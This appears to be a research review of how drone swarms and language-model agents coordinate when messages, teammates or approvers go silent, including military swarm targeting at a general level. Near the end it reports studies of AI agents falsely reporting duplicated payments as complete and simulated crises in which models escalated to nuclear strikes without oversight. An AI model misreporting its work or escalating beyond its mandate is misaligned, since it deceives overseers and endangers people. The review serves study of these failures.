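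Knowing about the other drones helps more when the group has spares. In the last column below, the planner sends 13 drones, and the fixed plan assigns two drones to each of three targets.

| How the drones choose | Targets missed: 10 drones, none lost | Targets missed: 10 drones, 3 lost | Targets missed: 13 drones, 3 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 35% | 48% | 35% |
| Fixed plan | 0% | 30% | 17% |
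| Fixed plan, with spares filling the gaps they detect | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The zero in the last column depends on the assumption that the spares detect every gap and share a rule for which spare fills which gap. Without such a rule, two spares may fly to the same gap and leave another open.

A fixed plan also depends on the targets staying where the planner expects them, and changing it late is risky. Suppose headquarters swaps the targets of drones 1 and 2 mid-flight, and the message reaches only drone 1. Both drones then attack target 2, and target 1 escapes. A planner who expects jamming should therefore stop changing the plan before the drones come within the jammer's range, even if better information arrives later.

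### Auctions and lost bids

Drones that can exchange messages can divide the targets in flight. A widely used method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009. It works like an auction without an auctioneer. Each drone keeps a table with the highest bid it knows of for each target and the name of the bidder. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which adapts the method to satellites, divides it into three phases:

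1. Each drone builds a bundle, a list of targets it intends to visit. It keeps adding the target that most improves its route, provided that its bid beats the highest one in its table.
2. It sends its bids to the other drones.
3. It compares the bids it receives with its own, and gives up any target for which another drone has bid more.

The drones repeat these phases until they agree. A drone that loses one target also gives up every target it added later, because it calculated those bids assuming it would be flying from the lost target.

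Suppose drone A bids 8 for a bridge and drone B bids 6. When B receives A's higher bid, it gives up the bridge and takes a fuel depot instead. If A's message doesn't arrive, both drones fly to the bridge and neither attacks the depot. A lost message can also leave the bridge unattacked. Suppose B receives A's bid and leaves the bridge to A, but A then switches to a better target. If A's message releasing the bridge is lost, B's table still lists the bridge as taken, so neither drone attacks it.

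Repeating each message helps if losses are independent. If a fifth of messages are lost at random, three in a row fail less than 1 per cent of the time. But interference often comes in bursts. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) model bursts in which one lost message makes the next much more likely to fail. With their settings and the same overall loss rate, three in a row fail about 14 per cent of the time.

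Lott and Honary compared six allocation methods in simulation. Four robots on a grid had to visit ten known targets, in 500 different layouts, with perfect communication and under 24 kinds of impaired communication. In a separate test, the robots had to settle the whole allocation before moving. Three methods became unreliable as communication got worse, including the version of the bundle auction designed for irregular messages. Two others produced a stable allocation under every condition tested. In one, each robot plans for its teammates as well as itself and uses messages to correct wrong predictions. In the other, each robot uses its own data to work out the best matching of all robots to all targets.

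Like pilots following the rule for failed radios, robots that have the same data and use the same method reach the same answer without negotiating. A lost message therefore matters only if it carried data the others lacked. The matching method also sent the fewest messages of the six methods and took about 5 milliseconds to allocate ten targets when communication was perfect. An evolutionary search took 1.3 seconds but gave slightly shorter routes for the busiest robot.

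Lost messages also change how far ahead a robot should plan. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) used simulations to test different limits on a robot's bundle, the list of targets it claims in advance. With perfect communication, robots using the auction travelled the least in total when each could claim up to twelve targets. With lost messages, the best limit fell to two. Robots with a limit of twelve then travelled 14 per cent farther in total than those with a limit of two, and their longest route was 30 per cent longer. A robot that claims twelve targets commits to most of them long before it reaches them, and if its plan changes, the others may never receive the update. The method in which robots predict their teammates' plans still did best with long bundles.

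Auctions also take time. In the satellite study, the usual rule for ending the auction needed so much computation that the satellites could not have finished before their schedules were due. A drone seconds from its target has the same problem, so an auction suits the flight out better than the final approach.

### Claims that fade

An auction table causes trouble when it still holds claims from drones that have been lost. One remedy is to let claims fade unless their owners renew them. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, simulated 34 drones that had to fill 34 positions to form a picture, such as a star or a heart. No drone knew how many others were still flying, and a destroyed drone sent no message to say it was gone.

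Each drone stores the claims to positions that it knows of and shares them with neighbours in radio range, who pass them on. While a drone holds a position, it strengthens its own claim at every step. Once the owner stops doing this, copies of the claim lose half their strength about every 18 steps. After about 79 steps, or 8 seconds at ten steps a second, the claim has fallen to a twentieth of its strength and other drones treat the position as free. Only the owner can strengthen a claim, so passing copies between drones cannot preserve a dead drone's claim.

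Two drones may still claim the same position. If both claims are recent and one is much stronger, the stronger claim wins. Otherwise the closer drone wins, and a drone's identification number breaks ties. When each drone receives the other's claim in the same step, exactly one gives way. If half of all messages are lost at random, both claims arrive in a quarter of steps, and the chance of this happening within ten steps is about 94 per cent. If only one claim arrives, the drones may briefly both leave or both stay. Unlike the two generals, they can soon correct the mistake, because hovering in the wrong place is reversible.

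In the hardest conditions, half of all messages were lost, the radio reached only ten times a drone's radius, the motors were three times as erratic as normal, and each drone could see only part of the picture. Across 240 runs, the swarm formed the picture 95 per cent of the time with Horaira's reference controller settings and 99 per cent with the best of five sets of settings. An auction whose claims never expired succeeded in about 5 per cent of runs, because a single wrong claim could block a position permanently.

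A separate test, in milder conditions, destroyed half the swarm without warning. The positions were ranked so that the most important half still made a recognisable picture. In 96 per cent of 80 runs, the 17 survivors refilled at least 90 per cent of the 17 most important positions within 400 steps, and with the best settings they always did. Drones that kept their original positions filled only about half of the important ones. The survivors in the ten-target example needed to refill the important positions in this way to save the radar.

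The repair took a median of 186 steps, compared with 27 for a central planner that always knew which drones had died. Waiting for dead drones' claims to fade accounted for about 40 per cent of the delay. As with any timeout, a shorter fading time would speed up repairs but cause more false alarms. When spare drones were already waiting near the picture, the median repair after the swarm lost a quarter of its drones took 37 steps, compared with 64 for the central planner.

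These results depend on some messages arriving. When Horaira switched off the sharing of claims, no run succeeded at any level of difficulty. That result applies to a swarm that starts without assignments, since drones with a fixed plan could have flown to their positions without communicating. Fading claims also don't always do better. In a test with an even shorter radio range and 80 per cent of messages lost, claims that never expired succeeded in 97 per cent of runs and fading claims in 77 per cent with the reference settings. The drones only had to form the picture in that test, so no claims from dead drones could get in the way.

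If all communication were jammed, each drone in this design would receive no renewals, see every other claim fade, and treat the other positions as vacant. Several drones might then leave their places for the same important one. A designer could reduce this risk by programming each drone to treat silence from one neighbour as a probable failure of that neighbour, but to treat silence from all its neighbours at once as probable jamming and keep its place.

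Horaira's simulation also handles collision avoidance separately from dividing up positions. Without exchanging messages, each drone measures the distance to its neighbours and stays on its own side of the midpoint, with a margin for error. In a comparison, all 720 runs without this rule had a collision, and none did with it. Five of more than 21,000 runs of Horaira's controller had a slight overlap, mostly in crowded swarms of 150 or 300 drones. The simulation is two-dimensional, has no wind and assumes that drones measure nearby positions exactly, so real aircraft would need wider margins.

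### Watching the other drones

Drones that can see one another can also infer who is going where. Ito and Kamimura (2026), in *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering*, describe robots that exchange no messages but know every target's location and how many robots it needs. Each robot follows the same steps:

1. It measures the positions of nearby robots. The measurements are inexact, include false readings and don't identify the robots.
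2. It matches the new measurements to the robots it is already tracking, and estimates how likely each of them is to exist and where it is.
3. It calculates a bid for every robot and target from the distances, for its teammates as well as itself.
4. It assigns the highest bids first until it has a target of its own.
5. It repeats the assignment as the robots move, and takes a majority vote over 20 time steps so that it doesn't keep switching.

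Each robot runs the whole auction itself, and the robots agree as long as their information about the scene matches. Ito and Kamimura report that the method divides the targets effectively in simulation, even with many false readings.

When a robot moves out of sensor range, the others project its last known movement forward and keep counting it, as confident as before that it exists. Ito and Kamimura assume that robots almost never break down, so a robot that fails out of sight may keep its target reserved for a long time. Even within range, if the sensor detects a neighbour nine times in ten, the paper's formula needs about six empty readings in a row before a robot drops a neighbour it has just seen clearly. This slow response suits a warehouse better than a battlefield, where drones disappear often.

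Robots can also coordinate by moving in ways that reveal their intentions. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) tested this on wheeled robots in a motion-capture laboratory. Three robots had to meet at one of two equally distant places without exchanging messages. They began undecided, but after a few measurements each moved in a way that made its choice clear, and all three converged on the same place. In another test, robots took exaggerated paths to show which target they were heading for. In one simulation, however, the robots could not tell one another's intentions and duplicated tasks. This is likely to happen when targets lie close together or in the same direction, because the paths towards them look alike until near the end.

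In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, Silveria, de Araujo and colleagues (2026) flew real drones that exchanged no messages. Three small quadcopters circled a moving ground vehicle to guard it against a fourth, which played the attacker. Each defender estimated the angles to the defenders ahead and behind, sped up if the one behind came close, and slowed down if it came close to the one ahead. This spaces the drones around the circle without assigning them places, so the method should also work if one drops out, although all three defenders stayed in the test flights.

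When the attacker came within 3.5 metres, the defenders left the vehicle and surrounded the attacker. They circled it until it came within a metre of the vehicle, then closed in. To avoid damage, they stopped just short of a collision and landed. The interception phase lasted about 40 seconds. While guarding the vehicle, the defenders stayed at least half a metre apart and estimated the vehicle's position to within about 3.5 centimetres.

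The drones really flew, but their sensing was partly simulated because they were too small to carry the necessary sensors. Cameras around the room measured their relative positions, and software added random errors. The researchers assumed that every drone could see in all directions and that nothing blocked its view. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.36 metres a second. The flights show that the method can work in a room, but the researchers don't report how many flights they ran or how many failed. The average gaps they report between the defenders add up to more than a full circle, so they cannot all be right.

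The assumption about clear views matters most when the drones have to act together. All three defenders could see the attacker arrive, so each could leave the vehicle without asking the others. Outdoors, a tree or the vehicle might hide the attacker from one of them. The other two would then leave without it, and the three would fail to coordinate. Sight can replace messages only if every drone that has to act sees the same thing at about the same time.

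### Behaviour learned with missing messages

Engineers can also train a swarm's software by trial and error in simulation, dropping some messages so that the software learns not to rely on them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes an earlier method, Message-Dropout, which discards messages from other agents at random. It also describes a method in which agents learn how long to wait for a late message, instead of using a timeout chosen by an engineer.

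*UC-PSRO* (2026) tested learned software in a simulated battle between swarms. The best version had been trained with missing messages, and its success rate rose from 35 to 62 per cent as the share of dropped messages went from none to three-quarters, so it was probably making poor use of the messages it received. A simple fixed rule that was given the objective's location and always steered towards it succeeded almost every time, although it lost more drones. The learned software had the harder problem, but the comparison suggests that a swarm should not be trained to solve a problem that a known destination already solves.

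In other simulations, performance declined gradually. In *AC-MASAC* (2026), drones flying in formation held their positions less precisely as they missed more updates from teammates, but they did not collide or scatter. The software in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) was never trained with missing messages. It planned only a short way ahead and revised the plan often, and its success rate fell smoothly as more messages were lost. In an example with 95 per cent of messages missing, only one robot finished its task.

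Learned or tuned software can fail sharply outside the conditions it was trained or tuned for. Horaira tuned one version of his controller on only two shapes, one of them a heart, and only the two middle levels of difficulty. In the hardest conditions that version never formed a heart, while settings chosen by hand succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Training with randomly dropped messages may therefore prepare a swarm poorly for a jammer that blocks every message for a minute.

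### What armies and companies have shown

Fielded systems mostly work without constant contact with the operator, but the drones still communicate with each other. The best-documented example is Swarmer's software, which Ukrainian units use. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, a typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. A person sets the target zone and orders the strikes using the reconnaissance drone's video. The drones then decide which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, remaining battery and bombs. The operator can send them an instruction only once a minute, which gives an enemy fewer transmissions to detect or jam.

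An officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times. His account is stronger evidence than the company's because he uses the software rather than sells it, but he gave no success rate and no comparison with three separately piloted drones. The software has worked in tests with up to 25 drones, and nobody has reported reaching its design limit of 690. Bombers that can carry up to 25 small bombs each can make several attacks, so a survivor can take over a lost partner's targets, which single-use drones cannot do.

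RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary by a land-warfare researcher at the London defence institute, contradicts the summary's claim that such swarms are a battlefield staple in Ukraine. It says that armies have shown swarms in live-fire trials but have not used them on any meaningful scale there, and that most current systems let one operator control many drones. The disagreement is partly over definitions, since three cooperating drones are a swarm by one definition and a small team by another. The commentary describes Operation Spiderweb, which used 117 partly autonomous drones, as only "swarm-like". Operators had selected the targets, so the operation is weak evidence that drones can divide targets among themselves.

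The American defence research agency DARPA tested cooperation more directly in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. In 2019 it announced that uncrewed aircraft over a test range in Arizona had shared information, divided tasks and continued the mission after losing contact with their commanders. The aircraft were real, but many of the threats and targets were simulated, and the agency was describing its own programme. The aircraft also continued to exchange some messages, so the test was more about losing contact with the operator than about losing the links between aircraft.

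Shield AI, the V-BAT's maker, says its Hivemind software lets teams of aircraft work without satellite navigation, communications or a remote pilot. The V-BAT's record against jammers is little help in judging this claim, because it concerns single aircraft, not several dividing targets without communicating.

Chinese claims need similar care. The state-owned company CETC announced in 2017 that it had flown 119 fixed-wing drones together, but that number doesn't show how the drones made decisions. RUSI notes that some popular images of Chinese swarms come from light shows in which every movement is programmed beforehand. Such shows can look perfectly coordinated even if no drone reacts to another. Researchers at Zhejiang University reported stronger evidence in *Science Robotics* in 2022. Their ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation, but they avoided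 one another partly by broadcasting their planned paths, so they too relied on a link.

A fair test of silent coordination would cut the links between the drones as well as the operator's link, remove a few drones without warning, and count the targets that the rest missed. It would compare that count with the result of a fixed plan that divided the targets before take-off. In the ten-target example with three drones lost, the fixed plan would miss 30 per cent of the targets, so a swarm that missed more would have done better to follow the plan.

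## What language-model agents do when a teammate or supervisor does not answer

An AI agent built on a language model works in a loop, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The model plans a step, and the program around it, called the harness, carries out the step and gives the model the result. Many steps are tool calls, or requests to outside software such as a billing service. In a pipeline, each agent passes its output to the next, so one agent might read an invoice, another check it and a third pay it.

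A tool call may time out, an earlier agent may stall, or a person may not answer a request for approval. The harness typically reports a timeout to the model as a short error message, and the model must then decide what to do.

### A payment that times out

Suppose the paying agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $80 and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost. The service may have charged the customer, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue and go through a minute later. The agent receives the same error in all three cases. The table shows how many times the customer pays.

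| What happened to the first request | Agent gives up | Agent retries at once | Agent checks the list of charges and retries if it finds nothing | Agent retries with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost on the way | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charged, but the reply got lost | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Charged a minute later | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Checking fails in the last row because the list is still empty when the agent looks at it.

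An idempotency key is a unique label for one intended action. The harness creates it before the first attempt and sends it with every retry, and the billing service stores it with the result. If the service receives a key it has already handled, it returns the stored result and charges nothing. If a retry arrives before the original, the service charges for the retry and ignores the original when it arrives. The agent can therefore keep retrying until it gets an answer, without knowing which row of the table applies. A fencing token is for shutting out an outdated holder instead.

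The idempotency key has to stay the same across retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period. The harness should store the key, because recomputing it in the next period would give a different key and allow a second charge. The formula can also block a legitimate payment if a customer owes the same amount twice in one period. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) uses an identifier for the intended action instead of the time period, which avoids both problems as long as the harness gives each new payment a new identifier.

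Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot replace a key unless there is a known limit on how long a request may take. To guarantee that a lost payment is eventually made, an agent must retry at some point. If the original request is only slow but outlasts the agent's wait, the agent sees the same evidence as if the request were lost, so it retries then too. Fischer and colleagues' theorem rests on the same difficulty in telling a stopped process from a slow one.

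### What current models do after a timeout

Li also tested nine recent models in 25,930 trials on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. In most trials, a program made one request fail in a chosen way, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. Each task included an instruction to do everything exactly once.

The six strongest models usually checked before retrying. When only the reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of trials. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the rate was 56 per cent. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74 per cent, because the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check. The agents duplicated nothing in trials without a fault.

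Some agents waited before retrying, but they didn't know how long to wait. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute after a slow request still duplicated it. Most had waited for the service's list to update, but the time that takes is unrelated to when a slow request will arrive. When Li's software enforced a wait of at least 120 seconds, longer than the true delay of 90, agents did everything exactly once in 99 per cent of trials. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait achieved this in only 84 per cent of trials, and each task took about 50 simulated minutes.

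Li then changed the services so that every action accepted a key. Agents attached one in 98 per cent of trials with a fault. In the four models Li used for this test, the duplicate rate fell from 61 to 9 per cent for slow requests and from 74 to 7 per cent for double deliveries. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining errors came mainly from agents that sent the first attempt without a key. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and both duplicated the action.

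Giving agents a way to check can also make them overconfident. The strongest models duplicated actions less often when the service offered no list to check (13 per cent) than when it did (28 to 31 per cent). They trusted the list even when it was out of date, but without one they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

In 90 per cent of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so people who read the reports would rarely have noticed these errors.

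An agent can avoid duplicating an action and still not know whether it happened. Xu replayed 96 stored model responses through a program that controls tool calls, and made the program fail at chosen moments. When the program used keys, kept a written record of each action and checked with the target after a crash, it caused no duplicates in 200 crashes and replays, compared with 117 in each of three simpler versions. With only the check removed, it still caused no duplicates, but it could not determine what had happened in any of 100 cases where it had crashed just after acting.

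The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the version with no safeguards. It also did not mark an action as finished without stored evidence, so when Xu made the evidence store fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. No model made decisions during these trials, so the results don't measure the models' judgement.

A reply can also arrive before the matter is settled. *FinalityBench* (2026) tests agents on payments that are not yet final. An agent can judge such a payment correctly and still lose the cost of the goods by acting too early.

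### When nobody approves

Many harnesses ask a person before the agent takes a risky step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how products do this. Claude Code shows the user the proposed change to a file, while Codex asks for permission to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. Administrators of the programming tool Cursor can set it to allow an action, warn about it, require a further check or refuse it. Microsoft's Agent Framework can have the agent consult a person when its confidence falls below a set level.

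If nobody answers, the harness can keep waiting, refuse the action or go ahead. Published designs mostly wait or refuse:

- *SemaClaw* (2026) pauses the agent until a reply arrives.
- *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) suspends only the action, so the agent can tell the user that it is waiting and work on something else.
- *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) sets a time limit, after which the action is either cancelled or kept on hold, as the organisation chooses.
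- *Faramesh* (2026) holds the action until a person decides, a timeout expires or new information arrives.

These designs are evidence of what engineers propose, but not of what commercial products do by default when a user walks away.

Going ahead without an answer would defeat the purpose of asking in the cases the UPA design is meant for, such as permanently blocking a bank account or releasing sensitive information. For a step that is easy to undo, such as renaming a draft, leaving the agent idle may do more harm than acting wrongly. The US Army's rule that a subordinate may proceed unless the commander refuses relies on a similar judgement.

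A hold stops an agent from acting without approval, but circumstances may change before the approval arrives. Suppose an agent asks at nine in the morning to pay a supplier, and the manager sees the request at five in the afternoon. By then a colleague may have paid by hand. Agent-First Tool API saves the exact request and resumes from the same point, so nobody can change the amount in between, but the saved request doesn't include the colleague's payment. After approval, Faramesh checks the action against its rules again using current information before running it, which would catch the second payment if someone had recorded the first.

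Li also tested an operator who never replied. Agents without extra safeguards duplicated actions in 26 per cent of these trials, compared with 28 per cent when the operator answered, so silence did not increase duplication. This is weak evidence, because agents may seldom have asked the operator anything. In the trials with a protective layer, which Li calls a guard, they asked only 6 per cent of the time.

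The guard sometimes made agents less likely to ask the operator. The model was told that the guard would check before any repeated action. After slow requests, GPT-6 Sol consulted the operator in 3 per cent of trials with the guard, compared with 12 per cent without it. Its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent because the guard could not detect a request still in transit either.

### When a partner does not answer

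Agents that write software together need to know what their partners are changing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program while exchanging messages with its partner. A test program then merged the two copies and checked both features. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features.

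Khatua and colleagues then stopped the agents from messaging each other, and the success rate did not change significantly. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, in which two agents edit the same lines in incompatible ways. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines, but often not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

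The researchers read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26 per cent, communication broke down. One agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply. Both carried on with assumptions that could conflict.

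The pairs that avoided merge conflicts suggest a better way to write such a message. They sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs that had conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29 per cent of pairs had a conflict, compared with 52 per cent otherwise. This difference held at seven of eight levels of difficulty, which suggests that it did not arise only because agents planned sooner on easier tasks. A plan is also useful if nobody answers it, because it tells the partner what the sender will do. Unlike an open question, "I will change lines 40 to 60 unless you object" establishes what happens if the partner does not reply.

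On 46 of the tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 69 per cent with two to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

Dividing the work beforehand avoids some of these problems. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* compared teams that received fixed assignments with teams whose members chose their own tasks and talked about them. The teams had up to five agents, all using the same model, and worked through sets of 20 small programming tasks. With fixed assignments, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as one agent. The self-organising teams ran at 0.88 times the speed of one agent. They overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the work those tasks depended on was ready. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed assignments.

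Fixed assignments left agents waiting longer for a slow teammate. In a typical round with fixed assignments, the slowest agent finished 2.6 seconds after the average. The gap was 1.4 seconds in self-organising teams, where a faster agent could pick up unfinished work. The experiments did not cover teammates that stop for good. Under a fixed plan, their jobs would go undone unless someone reassigned them, just as a lost drone's target went unhit.

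Agents can also fail together when every teammate answers. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates in which several agents discussed a question and settled on an answer. They studied 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended wrongly, and compared them with 500 that ended correctly. Even among the correct debates, 91 per cent contained an error somewhere. What differed was whether the agents recovered:

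| What went wrong | Share of correct debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| The group agreed too early | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong reading of the question persisted | 8% | 60% |
| An agent reasoned badly | 35% | 35% |

Agreement was poor evidence that an answer was correct, because agents often agreed by accepting one another's mistakes. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75 to 36 per cent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often went wrong after an agent had declined to answer. The debates used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most were smaller than the leading commercial models.

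### Choosing the same thing without messages

Two agents that cannot talk may still coordinate if one choice is obvious to both. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. If two people must name the same number from 1 to 100 to win a prize, random guesses match 1 per cent of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. For example, if 30 of 50 players choose one answer and 20 choose another, two players match 51 per cent of the time.

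When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People relied partly on shared culture, while the models tended to choose the middle option. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised them to the human level or above.

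More reasoning did not help agents choose the same answer. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so two agents with this habit would have chosen different answers. Teams of models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less.

That similarity helps when agents must act together but can hurt when each must do something different. If two copies of a model each take one of ten open jobs at random, they pick the same one one time in ten. If both find the first job the obvious choice, they pick the same one every time. They need a cue that points each agent to a different job, such as a number assigned in advance.

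In one of the experiments, two players' positions on a board provided such a cue. Without talking, each player decided which of them should get each disk. If they agreed, the chosen player received the disk's value. If not, both lost 20 per cent of it. GPT-oss-120B was paired with recorded choices by university students and did about as well as a rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. The students' average score was 32.0 with this model and 18.8 with a smaller version of it.

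Aharon and colleagues studied another kind of partner who cannot answer, a lost hiker. They showed models maps from 65 real searches and asked where the missing person would be. Telling the models to look for obvious places, such as trail junctions, reduced the average error by only 11 metres. The average error fell more, from 2,580 to 2,410 metres, in the 36 cases that another model had classed as having an obvious location. But that model had seen where searchers found the hiker, so a rescue team could not have sorted the cases this way during the search.

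### Whether better models will remove these failures

Many of these failures look like poor judgement, which newer models may correct. Li's results support this for errors that an immediate check can reveal, including lost replies, misleading error messages and half-finished batches. For these errors, differences between models accounted for 53 per cent of the variation Li could explain. The table gives the share of trials in which each model duplicated an action.

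| Model | An immediate check would reveal what happened | Request still on its way | Network delivered the request twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than the others with slow requests, though its true rate could plausibly be between 13 and 42 per cent. No model did better with double deliveries. Across both problems, whether the service accepted a key and what the agent could check together accounted for 81 per cent of the explained variation, and the choice of model accounted for 8 per cent.

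A better model can avoid duplicating a slow request by not repeating it. In about 99 per cent of the 84 trials in which an agent never retried, the action was done exactly once. But in all of these trials the original request eventually went through. If it had been lost, the action would have remained undone unless a person stepped in. The model has to risk either duplicating the action or leaving it undone, and Li found no sign that current models take the stakes into account. They repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6 per cent of trials and reversible ones in 6.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

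Careful behaviour also depended partly on the instruction to act exactly once. When Li removed it, the duplication rate for slow requests rose from 58 to 71 per cent across six models. For errors that a check could reveal, it rose from 29 to 51 per cent in the weaker models but only from 4 to 7 per cent in the strongest.

CooperBench tested models that their makers have since replaced, so its 25 per cent success rate may understate what pairs can do now. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training causes some of the difficulty, because developers teach models to distrust claims they cannot check, while an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to trust its partner's claims. They suggest that partners paste the relevant code into their messages so that the other agent can check those claims.

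Keys also give the service something to check, but agents can use them only with services that accept them. In Li's original simulation, only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and Li thinks many real services do worse.

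## Whether AI agents escalate when no one is there to check them

A designer who lets an agent keep acting when communication fails risks mistakes within the agent's task, such as charging a customer twice. The agent might also escalate by going beyond the task, for example by using more force than its superior would have allowed. Researchers have looked for escalation mostly in simulated crises in which language models play national leaders. No person approves the models' moves, so the simulations show what models choose unchecked, but only in situations the researchers wrote.

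### Eight nations over fourteen days

Much of this work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight agents built on the same model led invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. All moves took effect at once, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack, and no initial conflict.

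They scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The table shows the results when the game began without a conflict.

| Model | Average score per nation | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
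| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before its developers trained it on people's ratings to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its high rate of nuclear strikes suggests that such training matters a great deal.

A model's average escalation score can be a poor guide to how severe its actions get. GPT-4 scored 9.8 but took no violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score and still launched nuclear weapons. For an unsupervised agent, rare severe actions matter more than the average. Rivera and colleagues could not find a pattern that predicted these actions, and in some runs the score rose by more than half in one day.

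Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful opening with one small model, Mistral-7B. They expected it to escalate readily because its makers had done little to train it against harmful answers. Its average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score to 3.33. Asking each agent to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.76 and ended the nuclear strikes.

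The unmodified model made only about six nuclear strikes in ten runs, so their disappearance is weak evidence. With either change, nations still escalated somewhat by the last day. The study did not measure whether nations achieved their aims, so a nation that never defended itself would have scored very well.

### Three models in nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer crises between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 14 appearances per model. Each turn, each model, acting as its country's leader, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously and saw each other's announcements only afterwards. Actions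 ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Appearances with battlefield nuclear use | Appearances reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents raised the lesser nuclear action it had chosen to the maximum.

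GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario set a final turn. It used nuclear weapons in all eight appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without a deadline, where it also lost every game against another model. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look restrained. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the whole cause. But an agent that has lost contact often has a deadline too, such as a battery running down or a lease about to expire.

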